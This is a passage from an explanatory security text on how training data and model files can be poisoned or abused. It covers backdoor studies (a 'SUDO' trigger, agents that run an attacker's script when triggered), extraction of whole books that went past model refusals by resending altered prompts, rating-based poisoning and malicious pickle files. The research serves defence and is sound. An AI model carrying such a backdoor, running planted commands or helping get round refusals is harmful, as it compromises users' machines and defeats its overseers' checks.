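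Carlini and colleagues used 18 months of Wikipedia's edit history to estimate how much malicious text could enter a snapshot, without making any edits. About 32% of reversions had taken more than an hour. With the best timing, 6.5% of English articles would have entered the snapshot with malicious text in them. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were more exposed than the English one, and the highest estimate was 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict.

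The 6.5% figure is better read as the chance that one edit succeeds than as the share of Wikipedia an attacker could realistically corrupt. The calculation assumes an attempt on every article and ignores edit rate limits and IP bans. Within those assumptions, the estimate is conservative because it uses pessimistic bounds on the timing and allows only one attempt per article.

Wikipedia could copy the articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so an attacker who didn't know the order would succeed with only about a tenth of articles. Or it could hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before release. Carlini and colleagues estimate that editors undo about 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the hold would cut the vandalism left in the snapshot to a fifth. Patient attackers could still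 choose rarely edited articles or make changes that look correct to a human reader.

### Repairs and new measurements

After Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers, six of the ten datasets added SHA-256 hashes of their images. A hash is a short value computed from a file's bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to alter a file and keep the same SHA-256 hash. An option to check hashes was also added to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests that Carlini and colleagues logged. This stops split-view poisoning for anyone who turns the option on. But three more datasets were released without hashes in 2023, after the first version of the paper. Researchers at the foundation that runs Wikipedia acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to its snapshots.

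Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original hashes. A user who accepts only matching images therefore loses about two thirds of the dataset, including many images that sites had resized or re-encoded for harmless reasons. A looser hash that tolerates small changes would keep more images, but attackers can craft images to fool it.

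The paper's conference reviewers complained that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked it. Their table does list hashes for two small face datasets, but hardly any download scripts checked them. The reviewers were right that the attack breaks no security mechanism, but it is still a practical problem if most users leave the mechanism off.

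Wikipedia is only a small part of modern training data, about 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Graf and colleagues took up the rest of the web in 2026 and asked how often a comment left by a stranger on somebody else's page would reach a training set. They multiply three probabilities:

**P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(extracted text contains the comment) × P(filters keep the page)**

**0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013**

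The first figure comes from a scan of 181,857 pages in a recent Common Crawl release. For the other two, Graf and colleagues replaced real comments in stored copies of pages with their own text, without posting anything on live sites, and ran the extraction and filtering software. Roughly one attempt in 750 succeeded. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, though only some 6,300 of those pages would have comments. Placing text in advertisements on other people's pages did not work because the text that crawlers extract doesn't include the advertisements' content.

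The result is plausible but probably somewhat high. The 3.4% figure covers pages with a recognisable comment system, but many of them require an account or a moderator's approval to post a comment. The target of 250 also comes from an experiment with much longer documents full of gibberish, while the test comments averaged fewer than 40 words. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In a separate test of this step, the rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two thirds of the false claims.

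### How many documents are enough

The figure of 250 comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others. Earlier work assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. That would protect large models, because an attacker would need to control more data as the training set grew.

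Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget well, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets), then several hundred random tokens. The attacker's aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

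The measure of the attack's success was perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger already means the text is visibly broken. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

If k poisoned documents (or tokens) suffice whatever the corpus size N, the share an attacker needs is

**k / N**

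and it falls in proportion as N grows. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them make 420,000 tokens. The last column shows what an attacker would have needed under the older assumption.

| Parameters | Training tokens (N) | 250 documents as a share of N | Documents that make up 0.1% of N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
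| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

Collecting more clean text therefore does not dilute the attack, possibly because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean data. A larger crawl may even help the attacker, because it includes more pages that strangers can write to.

In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on text that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, but each example was less effective when many were packed into the same batch. The researchers suspect that the attack requires a certain number of separate updates on poisoned text.

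Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo switched to German in more than 80% of triggered tests once the data held between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In an equation fitted to these runs, the required number rises with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. That growth is extremely slow, but it explains the "near" in the title. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, mattered more than dataset size, and changing it moved the requirement from 20 examples to 90.

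The figure of 250 documents applies to one simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters and is not a universal constant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise notes that the result doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to leak data.

*SilentCall* (2026) supports the general pattern, but with a much higher threshold. It reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, in which the attacker tried to make the model secretly call outside tools. The model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, but it often did from about 1,000. The clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, so this tests the independence from N over a much narrower range than Souly and colleagues did. The attacker also needed enough clean examples,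 because with too few the model misbehaved even without the trigger, which made it easy to catch.

### Whether the backdoor survives

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which might remove what it learned from the poisoned data. Souly and colleagues left this question mostly open. When they trained the poisoned Pythia to answer German questions in English, the switch to German almost disappeared. But that training directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor cannot deliberately train against it.

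Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more realistic case by training models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then trained each model in three more stages, using only clean data, to act as an agent that runs commands on a computer. The poisoned data trained the models to download and run a script from the attacker's server whenever the trigger appeared. One trigger was a string of rare characters. The other was any file path containing "anthropic", which could appear in a user's request without any help from the attacker.

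With the file-path trigger, the largest model issued the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 10.5% for the rare string. Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never issued it, and they scored within a point of clean models on ordinary benchmarks, so a normal evaluation would not reveal the problem. The most effective documents were ordinary-looking prose, such as notes on a software change, that stated the rule as a fact, rather than imitations of conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns a belief from such text and that later training never contradicts it.

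These results do not hold for small numbers of poisoned documents. A share of 0.1% is about half a million documents. When Hu and colleagues cut this to 2,500, still with 32 attempts per prompt, success with the rare string fell from 20.0% to 1.4%, with one training run at each amount. Those 2,500 documents contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that had reliably produced gibberish. The more complex behaviour therefore seems to need far more poison, though Hu and colleagues did not try the much stronger file-path trigger at the lower amounts. They also used only one corpus size, so their experiment does not show whether the required number of documents is independent of N.

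The evidence on model size is mixed. Hu and colleagues' backdoor grew stronger with size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. Graf and colleagues planted simple preferences, such as for Airbus over Boeing, in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After clean fine-tuning, their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while models with at least 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. The experiments differ in the behaviour planted, the model sizes and the later training, so extending either trend to models hundreds of times larger would be rash.

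### Why poisoning is not a break-in

An attacker can poison training data using only permissions he already has, whereas someone who breaks into a company has to obtain a permission it did not grant, for instance by stealing a password for the model store. The poisoner is allowed to edit his own website or comment on a public page. The crawler is allowed to read that page, the filters are allowed to keep it, and the training job is allowed to write the model. Because the job computes the model's parameters from the data, the attacker influences a file that he has no permission to open.

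This resembles Hardy's compiler, which overwrote the billing records because a user had named them as the output file. Hardy could propose a remedy, though, because the compiler didn't need its own authority over the directory to write a file that a user had named. Taking away the data's influence would defeat the purpose of a training job, which is to let the data shape the model. Under Biba's low-water mark policy, the finished model would drop to the integrity level of the least reliable page in the training set, which is close to zero for a web corpus.

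Access logs are little help against data poisoning, since every entry is legitimate. Once a model has trained on a poisoned text, blocking whoever wrote it does not remove the text's influence from the parameters. It is also hard to say what counts as poisoning, because a sincere but mistaken page does similar damage. In 2019, Marshall and colleagues called data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning, citing the lack of standard ways to detect or counter it and the reliance on uncurated public data.

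An attacker can escalate privileges once the model receives permissions of its own. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the attacker starts out able to publish text and ends up able to run code on the machines of people who use the agent. No access check fails, because the agent has permission to run commands for its user.

### Defences and their limits

A matching hash shows that data has not changed since the hash was computed, but the data may already have been poisoned by then. If an attacker controls a page before the maintainer indexes it, the poisoned version will pass the check and a later corrected version will fail. The hash must also cover the content an attacker could change. One release of LAION-5B came with hashes of the image addresses and captions but not of the images, which a domain's new owner can replace.

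A digital signature on a dataset identifies who published it, so the customer can tell a maintainer's release from a stranger's copy. But a maintainer can still sign a poisoned collection, just as SolarWinds validly signed altered software. Signatures also don't stop a dishonest or compromised maintainer from giving different customers different versions. Carlini and colleagues propose a public log of maintainers' releases, modelled on the logs that expose wrongly issued website certificates, so that everyone can check that they received the same list.

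Provenance records show where each document came from, when the crawler fetched it and which programs changed it. They are most useful after the developer discovers bad data and needs to find everything else from the same source. If they include the date a domain last changed hands, the developer can also use them to spot a likely split-view attack before training. Marshall and colleagues advise asking whether data suppliers have a way to report a compromise to their customers, since even complete records are little use if nobody reports which source was compromised. The records can also be wrong if the program that writes them is faulty or compromised.

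Allowlists limit the crawler to approved sites, which excludes most anonymous pages along with much of the variety that makes web text useful. Approved sites can still carry text written by strangers, as Wikipedia does, and almost any list would include Wikipedia. A domain name also stays on the list after its owner changes. Carlini and colleagues consider any choice of trusted domains for the whole web ad hoc at best. They suggest accepting a claim only if many sites carry it, which forces an attacker to control many sites but also discards true information that appears on only one site.

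The value of filtering depends on how many poisoned documents it catches. If a filter catches a fraction r of them, an attacker who needs k in the training set must get

**k / (1 − r)**

as far as the filter. For k = 250, a filter that catches 90% raises the number to 2,500, and one that catches 99% raises it to 25,000. That is a worthwhile increase in cost. But r is not a fixed property of the filter, because attackers can run the publicly released filters on their own text and rewrite it until it passes. The prose documents of Hu and colleagues contain no chat formatting for a filter to recognise, and the file-path trigger contains no strange characters.

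Human inspection scales badly because a small number of poisoned documents can be enough for an attack, even in a very large dataset. If 250 documents in 250 million are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 10,000 at random has about a 1% chance of seeing one. Marshall and colleagues also mention methods that watch for daily shifts in the data or reject examples that make the model perform worse. These methods suit attacks that damage the model broadly, but a good backdoor doesn't affect ordinary performance, so testing for that won't reveal it.

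Retraining from a clean snapshot is the most thorough repair, but the developer has to know which snapshot is clean. A snapshot of the web keeps any poison that was there when it was taken, and the earliest bad document may be years older than the first suspicious answer. Retraining a large model is also very expensive. Further training on clean text is cheaper, but in experiments by Souly and colleagues the backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. The accounting company downloaded its pretrained model, so it cannot rerun the original training. It can only replace the model or ask the publisher for a new one.

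Because nobody can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check what the agent does. Software outside the model can confine the agent to an isolated environment, allow only listed commands, or ask a person to approve risky ones. These controls work whatever the trigger, as long as the harm is an action the software can recognise. They don't help against a model that has learned to recommend one aircraft maker over another.

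## When users' data becomes training data

A company can also train a model on what its own customers type, the answers they receive and the ratings they give. It collects this data from logged-in users instead of by crawling the web, and the users usually didn't write their messages for the public. Training a model on the data means using it for a new purpose.

### After the answer

When a bookkeeper pastes a client's overdue invoice into a consumer chatbot and asks for a polite reminder, the provider still has the invoice after the chatbot answers. Providers store prompts for more than one reason. For its API, OpenAI distinguishes application state, which some features need to work, from abuse monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses and help the company enforce its rules. A user can usually delete a conversation from her history, but the provider decides what goes into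 an abuse log.

In *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic promises to remove a deleted consumer Claude chat from its storage within 30 days. If its automated systems flag a chat as violating its rules, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. Legal duties and disputes can extend any of these periods.

People read some of the conversations. According to Notebookcheck, Google's reviewers include its own staff and outside contractors, and Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before they see it. This helps hide the bookkeeper's identity, but it also means deleting her history doesn't delete the reviewed copy, which Google keeps for up to three years. To honour an owner's later wishes, a company must be able to tell which data is hers, and disconnecting the account removes that link. The invoice may still name the client, who never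 used the chatbot and had no setting to change.

The last step is selection for training. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists four ways a consumer conversation can be selected: the user allows training in her settings, the safety systems flag the conversation, she submits it as feedback, or she joins a programme that involves training. Switching the setting off therefore prevents only the first. Anthropic itself decides whether to select flagged conversations, and says it uses them to detect violations and enforce its rules, which includes training models for its safety team.

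### Current terms

The table compares the main rules at three providers. It draws on OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (updated March 2026), Google's *We’re updating controls in the Gemini app* (November 2026) and Anthropic's retention pages, including *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. The 30-day figure for temporary ChatGPT conversations comes from Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*. The figure for OpenAI's API comes from ConductAtlas, an automated policy tracker that quotes OpenAI's terms.

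| Service | Training by default | How the customer changes this | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for individuals | Yes | Opts out, for new conversations | 30 days for temporary chats |
| OpenAI's API and business products | No | Opts in | 30 days for the API, or none by agreement |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Yes | Switches the training setting off | Up to 5 years with training on, otherwise up to 30 days after deletion |
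| Anthropic's API and business products | No | Opts in or submits feedback | 30 days for the API, with exceptions; up to 30 days after deletion for saved chats |
| Gemini app | Yes | Uses a training setting separate from chat history | The user's chosen period, or about two months with history off; up to 3 years for reviewed chats |

Under an earlier version of its *Privacy Policy*, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if its systems had flagged them, the user had reported them, or the user had explicitly opted in. In 2025, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* replaced this rule and gave existing users until 8 October to choose whether to allow training on their chats. Anthropic presented the change as giving users a choice, while Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, classed it as a move from opt-in to opt-out.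 Both descriptions are fair, since users had to respond to a pop-up, but the company may now use their chats unless they disable the setting.

The new rule covers both new and resumed chats, so a user who reopens an old conversation can bring it into the five-year period. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists further revisions in 2026 that left the training choice in place. The July revision added details about the data that passes between Claude and other companies' apps when a user connects them.

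Opting out also works differently from one company to another. Engadget warns that it never applies to old chats, but Anthropic promises to leave a user's previous chats out of future training once she opts out. The promise doesn't cover training runs already in progress or finished models.

Google's change in November 2026 lets Gemini users keep their chat history while keeping new conversations out of training. Previously, they had to give up their history to opt out. UA.News' *Google separates Gemini chat history and AI training settings* notes that users have to find the new setting themselves, and McNeal (2026), in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training*, reported that the update would arrive over the following weeks. Users who want as little storage as possible are worse off, because Google will keep chats for around two months instead of 72 hours when history is turned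 off. Google gives safety as the main reason for the longer period.

### Controllers and processors

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) assigns duties according to who decides what happens to personal data. A controller decides the purposes and means of processing the data, and a processor handles it on the controller's behalf.

Suppose the clinic is in Dublin and uses Anthropic's API to draft replies to its patients. The clinic is the controller because it decides why to process their messages, and Anthropic is the processor. Anthropic describes its commercial services in the same way. A patient who wants her message deleted should ask the clinic, which passes the request to Anthropic. If she types her symptoms into the consumer version of Claude instead, Anthropic is the controller, and it names its Irish subsidiary as the company responsible for users in the European Economic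 Area.

These roles determine who needs a legal basis for the processing, who answers the patient's requests, and whose instructions the provider must follow. They also limit reuse. If Anthropic trained a general model on the clinic's messages for its own purposes, the law would treat it as a controller for that use, because it would have chosen the purpose. A company's role therefore depends on how it is using the data, and it can hold both roles for the same text.

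The contract has to settle the rest, including how long the provider keeps logs and whether the clinic allows any training. Some customers have agreements under which the provider retains nothing. Anthropic may anonymise an organisation's data for research and keep it longer if the contract permits. The roles and the contract don't physically stop the provider from reading the messages. Preventing that would take something like hardware that hides data from its operator.

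Users' legal rights also depend on where they live. Meta gives American users of its chatbot no way to opt out of training, according to Engadget, while people in Britain and the EU can object through a form.

### How training data returns in answers

Memorisation means that a model's parameters encode specific training data. In training-data extraction, someone gets the model to output that data word for word or nearly so. In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries only to work out whether it was in the training set. Membership alone can be sensitive, for example if the set consists of patients with one disease.

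Training also removes the access rules that protected a record. The accounting company's ticket database can check which customer may read which ticket, but a model fine-tuned on the tickets has no such check in its parameters, so anyone who can query the model can try to extract any ticket. In Bell–LaPadula terms, the model should have the secrecy level of the most secret record it was trained on, but a public assistant has the lowest level.

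The usual test for extraction takes 100 tokens of known training data, gives the model the first 50, and counts a success if it produces the other 50 exactly. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, attempted something much longer. In August and September 2025 they tried to recover whole books from four commercial models through their public interfaces. They gave each model a short passage from the beginning of a book and asked for the continuation. Two of the models refused, so the researchers sent randomly altered versions of the request until one worked. They moved to the next phase only if the answer passed this test:

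**longest run of words shared with the real continuation / number of words in the real continuation ≥ 0.6**

They then kept asking for more until the model refused, reached an ending or used up the budget. Their final measure counts only long passages that match the book almost exactly, as a share of the whole book. These are the best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Altered requests before one worked | Share of the book recovered |
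|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | none needed | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

The rows come from single runs with different settings, so they can't be used to rank the models by risk. Across the eleven copyrighted books tested, most experiments recovered 10% or less, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly all of two copyrighted books and two older ones. All four models are now old, but the method still worked on some of the systems in December 2025, three months after the researchers warned the companies.

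Anthropic tells users that models do not store text like a database and cannot access the original training data after training. This describes the mechanism accurately, but a reader could wrongly conclude that a model cannot reproduce text from its training data.

Extraction rates for famous books are a poor guide to the risk for the bookkeeper's invoice. In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) found that extraction rates rose with a book's popularity, probably because popular books appear many times in the training data. An invoice pasted once into a chat lacks that repetition. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites Luo and colleagues' argument that cues in the prompts can inflate estimates of memorisation. But it also cites early work that extracted hundreds of exact sequences, some of them rare and sensitive, so text that appears only once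 may still be extractable. Repetition may also be more common than users expect, since a company's standard contract or email footer can occur in thousands of conversations.

Training a model to refuse may only hide the text. Ma and colleagues confirmed that changing a tiny fraction of the parameters in an instruction-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 undid its protections against verbatim output.

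Membership inference is much harder on pretraining data. A simple attack guesses that a text was in the training set if the model predicts it unusually well. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan and colleagues tested several such attacks on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on a known public corpus. In most settings the attacks barely beat random guessing. The researchers attribute this partly to the model passing over a huge corpus only a few times, so that each text leaves little trace. New texts also often share phrases with old ones, which makes members and non-members harder to tell apart. In some earlier successes, the members and non-members came from different periods, so the attack could succeed by detecting a text's date.

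This is reassuring for someone whose message appeared once in a very large corpus. It is less reassuring for a customer who fine-tunes a model on several passes through a few thousand tickets, because the corpus is small and the training repeats each ticket. The weakness of these attacks also hurts users who want to check a provider's promises. If the bookkeeper opts out, she can't reliably test the model to find out whether the provider complied.

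### How users can change the model

Users also influence the model, most directly by rating its answers. Providers can train the model on these ratings to give more of the kind of answers users liked. Ratings seem harmless because users only judge text the model wrote, and thousands of honest ratings should outweigh one dishonest person's.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The attacker has an ordinary account and can only write prompts and rate answers. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and gives a good rating when it picks the false one. The random choice matters because the training method changes the model little if it already gives the false answer every time, and the attacker has nothing to reward if it never does.

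The researchers simulated the attack on Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using 2,000 training examples, 200 of them poisoned. One false claim concerned an invented animal called a "wag". In multiple-choice tests, the model chose the false description 5% of the time before the attack and 65% afterwards, when the attacker's prompts had included the question itself. For false financial news, the share rose from 34% to 80.7%. The model's score on a short standard benchmark of general ability hardly changed.

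The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, as Souly and colleagues also found in their pretraining experiments. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that poisoned examples all push the model in one direction, and that honest ratings on other subjects don't counteract them.

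The results were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Even when 2,000 of 5,000 examples were poisoned, it went back to its original knowledge on the invented animal and the financial news. In a preliminary run with 5,000 of 10,000 examples poisoned, it gave false answers 16% of the time. The exception was insecure programming, where training on the original 200 poisoned examples led the model to write code that skipped a security check in 60% of open-ended tasks. The researchers think it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to override a fact.

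With DPO, another common training method, the reported figures were only 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to their main results, which is hard to accept next to 65%. They also didn't test a commercial provider's filters. The study is good evidence that a few hundred dishonest ratings can matter, but it only weakly supports the idea that one person could teach a commercial chatbot an arbitrary falsehood.

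Kim and colleagues' comparison of assertions and requirements shows the mistake. The provider can check that a logged-in user gave the rating and that its own model produced the answer. But it only assumes that the rating reflects the answer's quality, and that the model would have written something similar without being told what to write. Limiting ratings per account would help, though an attacker can open more accounts. Filters could also drop ratings on answers that mostly repeat the prompt.

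According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company doesn't train on business customers' conversations by default, but it may train on those that users rate. Clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button stores the whole related conversation for up to five years. Raw content from connected services such as Google Drive is excluded unless someone copied it into the chat. An employee who only means to report a bad answer may therefore release a client's details without the authority to do so. Owners of Claude's Team and Enterprise plans can disable the buttons, which is sensible for any organisation that handles other people's data.

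Customers have more influence through fine-tuning interfaces because they supply the training examples themselves. The provider trains a variant of its model on the uploaded data, often as an adapter, a small set of extra parameters. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. Zhou and colleagues treat the customer who uploads the data as a separate class of adversary, whose aims may include removing the model's safety training or implanting a behaviour. If the provider uses the adapter only for that customer's requests, the damage is limited to the customer and the people who use its product, whereas ratings used to train a shared model can affect everyone who uses that model.

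### Defences before and after training

Providers can keep business data and training data in separate stores. OpenAI's listing in Slack's app directory describes pipelines designed to keep the two apart and an identifier that marks each organisation's data. This separation prevents a training job from accidentally reading the wrong folder. It doesn't cover data that a customer's own staff submit as feedback, and outsiders mostly have to trust the provider's account of it.

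Removing data before training is more reliable, but only if the provider checks users' choices at the right time. A user may allow training in March and withdraw permission in April, before a training run in May. If the provider checked her setting only when it copied the chat, it would use her data against her wishes. This is a temporal gap in Kim and colleagues' sense. To avoid it, the provider needs to compare the training set with current settings and deletions just before each run. Copies that it has already unlinked from accounts are harder to match to those records.

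Anthropic also disconnects chats from user IDs and uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. These tools can find a card number more easily than a remark that identifies someone only to people who know her. Disconnection is also not always permanent, because Anthropic reserved the right in its earlier privacy policy to link flagged material back to a user to enforce its rules.

Differential privacy limits what training can reveal about any one record. A training procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results and any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record,

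**Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]**

A small ε means that the result would have been almost as likely without the record. Developers usually cap each example's effect on an update and add random noise, which achieves this with a small added allowance for failure. The definition limits membership inference. If S contains the results that lead an attacker to answer "yes, it was in the set", the left side is the fraction of members for which the attacker says yes, and the right side is e^ε times that fraction for non-members. With ε = 1, an attacker who wrongly says yes for 1% of non-members can correctly identify at most 2.7% of members. With ε = 8, the factor is about 3,000 and the guarantee allows an almost perfect attack, though a real attack may do much worse.

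The strength of the guarantee depends on the unit it protects as much as on ε. If it covers one chat and a user contributed k of them, the guarantee for all her chats together weakens to kε. With twenty chats at ε = 0.5, her data could change the probability of a given outcome by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000, so a provider that wants to protect people should define a record as everything one person wrote. The noise also makes the model less accurate, and the guarantee doesn't hide a secret that many users mention. The same arithmetic applies to dishonest ratings, so a strict limit on the influence of one rating is only a weak limit on a hundred coordinated ones.

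Once training has finished, deleting the stored record leaves the model as it was. At each step t, the training job changes the parameters θ according to an example x:

**θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η × g(θ(t), x(t))**

Here η is the learning rate and g is the gradient, which gives the direction of the change. Erasing x(t) from a disk doesn't alter θ(t+1). Subtracting that update afterwards doesn't work either, because the job calculated every later update from parameters that already included it. As with poisoned data, the exact remedy is to retrain without the record, starting from a copy of the model that predates it, but this takes a lot of compute.

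Less compute-intensive methods, known as machine unlearning, adjust the trained model until it no longer reproduces the record. Their success is hard to confirm because a failed extraction may mean only that the tester used the wrong prompt, and membership inference is too weak on pretraining data to show whether the record is gone. A provider can also filter a known text out of the model's answers, but the parameters still encode it.

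Courts have begun to consider whether those parameters are a copy. Ahmed and colleagues cite a German ruling against OpenAI that memorised works inside a model can infringe copyright, although the case was under appeal in January 2026. In two American cases, courts found that training can be fair use, with limitations, but noted that the plaintiffs had not shown substantial extraction of their works.

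## Datasets and model files that run code

The accounting company's assistant began as a pretrained model from a public hub. A model file is mostly numbers, but a program has to load it into memory as a working model. In several common formats, the file's contents determine which functions that program calls, so a stranger who writes the file may be able to run code on the company's machines before the model answers any questions.

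### How loading a file runs code

Developers write most machine-learning software in Python, which includes a module called pickle for saving objects to disk. An object is anything a program builds in memory, such as a model with its layers and settings. A pickle file stores the steps for rebuilding the object, and Python carries them out when it loads the file. These steps typically import a function, call it with stored values and keep the result. In a legitimate model file, the functions create arrays and layers, but a file can specify any function that Python can import, including ones that run system commands or open network connections. Pickle is designed to work this way, and Python's documentation warns against loading untrusted files.

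PyTorch, one of the main machine-learning libraries, has long used pickle for its model files. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that pickle-based formats accounted for just over 55% of the models on Hugging Face in July 2024.

A repository, the folder in which a hub keeps one model or dataset, can also contain its author's own Python files. A researcher who invents a new kind of layer often can't describe it in a configuration file that existing libraries understand, so she publishes the code with the model to save users from writing the layer themselves. Hugging Face's transformers library downloads and runs this code while loading the model if the user allows it by turning on an option called trust_remote_code. But in 2024, loading a dataset ran its script by default. Zhao and colleagues reported that Hugging Face planned to require explicit permission.

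Configuration files can cause the same problem. They usually hold plain settings, such as the number of layers, but some programs treat certain fields as templates, meaning text with slots to fill in. If slots can contain expressions, the program evaluates them, so whoever wrote the field decides what the program computes. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) reports that the intruder in July 2026 used a template in a dataset's configuration and a remote-code loader.

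### The loader's permissions

A user with a hub account can upload files to their own repositories. When someone else loads one of those files into a process on their own machine, any code in it runs with that process's permissions. The operating system runs the whole process under one identity, so it can't give the uploader's code fewer rights than the user's own code.

At the accounting company, the process is the training job. Its environment variables, the named settings a program receives at startup, may include passwords and access tokens for the hub or for cloud storage. Its mounted storage holds the training set, which includes the customers' tickets, and the folder for the finished model. It probably has network access too, since it downloads files. The uploader had no permissions at the company, but her code can now read the tickets, replace the finished model and send data out.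 The training job was allowed to do all of these things, so an access check on any of them would pass.

Unlike a data poisoner, an attacker who writes a malicious pickle file gains a job's permissions as soon as the job loads the file, which is ordinary privilege escalation.

### What researchers found on the hubs

Zhao and colleagues looked for such files on a copy of Hugging Face kept by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Over about three months in 2024, they examined 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets. They found 91 malicious models, of which 76 used a form of pickle and 15 used Keras, a machine-learning library. Only 6,578 datasets had loading scripts, and nine of those scripts were malicious.

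One dataset script stole passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser. Another sent a list of the machine's running processes to an outside server. One account had published ten models that connected to addresses in Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland and gave a remote party control of the machine. The account's owner had labelled them "for research use" and warned people not to download them, but the connections worked. The total of 91 also includes harmless demonstrations by researchers, so it overstates the number of real attacks the scan found, though the scan may have missed others.

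*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examines how often repositories contain custom loading code and how five platforms handle it.

| Platform | Repositories | With custom code | Checks and warnings, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.74%) | Automatic scans of uploads, warning banners, file badges |
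| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.20%) | No scans or warnings documented |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.65%) | Warning after the download |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | Maintainers review contributions |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | Prompt asking whether to trust the repository |

Only a small share of the repositories on the large platforms have custom code, but the five platforms together have about 46,000 that do. Some are probably duplicates, since OpenCSG copied thousands of repositories from elsewhere in 2024. On the three large platforms, Siddiq and colleagues also counted any repository that had a custom-code tag or a file with one of several standard names, and some of those models may load without the custom code.

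The researchers then ran four scanners for model files, including ClamAV and PickleScan, which Hugging Face applies to uploads. The scanners found nothing in the Python code that runs during loading, but this isn't reassuring because they mainly inspect saved model files, not the code beside them. General code-analysis tools produced warnings, but few suggested malicious code. On Hugging Face, one tool flagged 7.70% of the repositories with custom code, but 78% of its findings were for a low-risk way of checking assumptions in code. A tool that matches known malware patterns flagged 6.98%, and most of its matches were for a 3D graphics format. The study is therefore good evidence of how much custom code there is, but it doesn't estimate how much of that code is malicious.

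Warnings also depend on users understanding them. Siddiq and colleagues read just over 600 online developer discussions and found that many developers believed trust_remote_code only let the library read a model's metadata. Others confused it with pinning a revision, which means always loading the same version of a repository. Without pinning, a user may load code that the author changed after the user reviewed it. None of the five platforms ran custom code in a full sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach.

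### Scanners and a safe mode that failed

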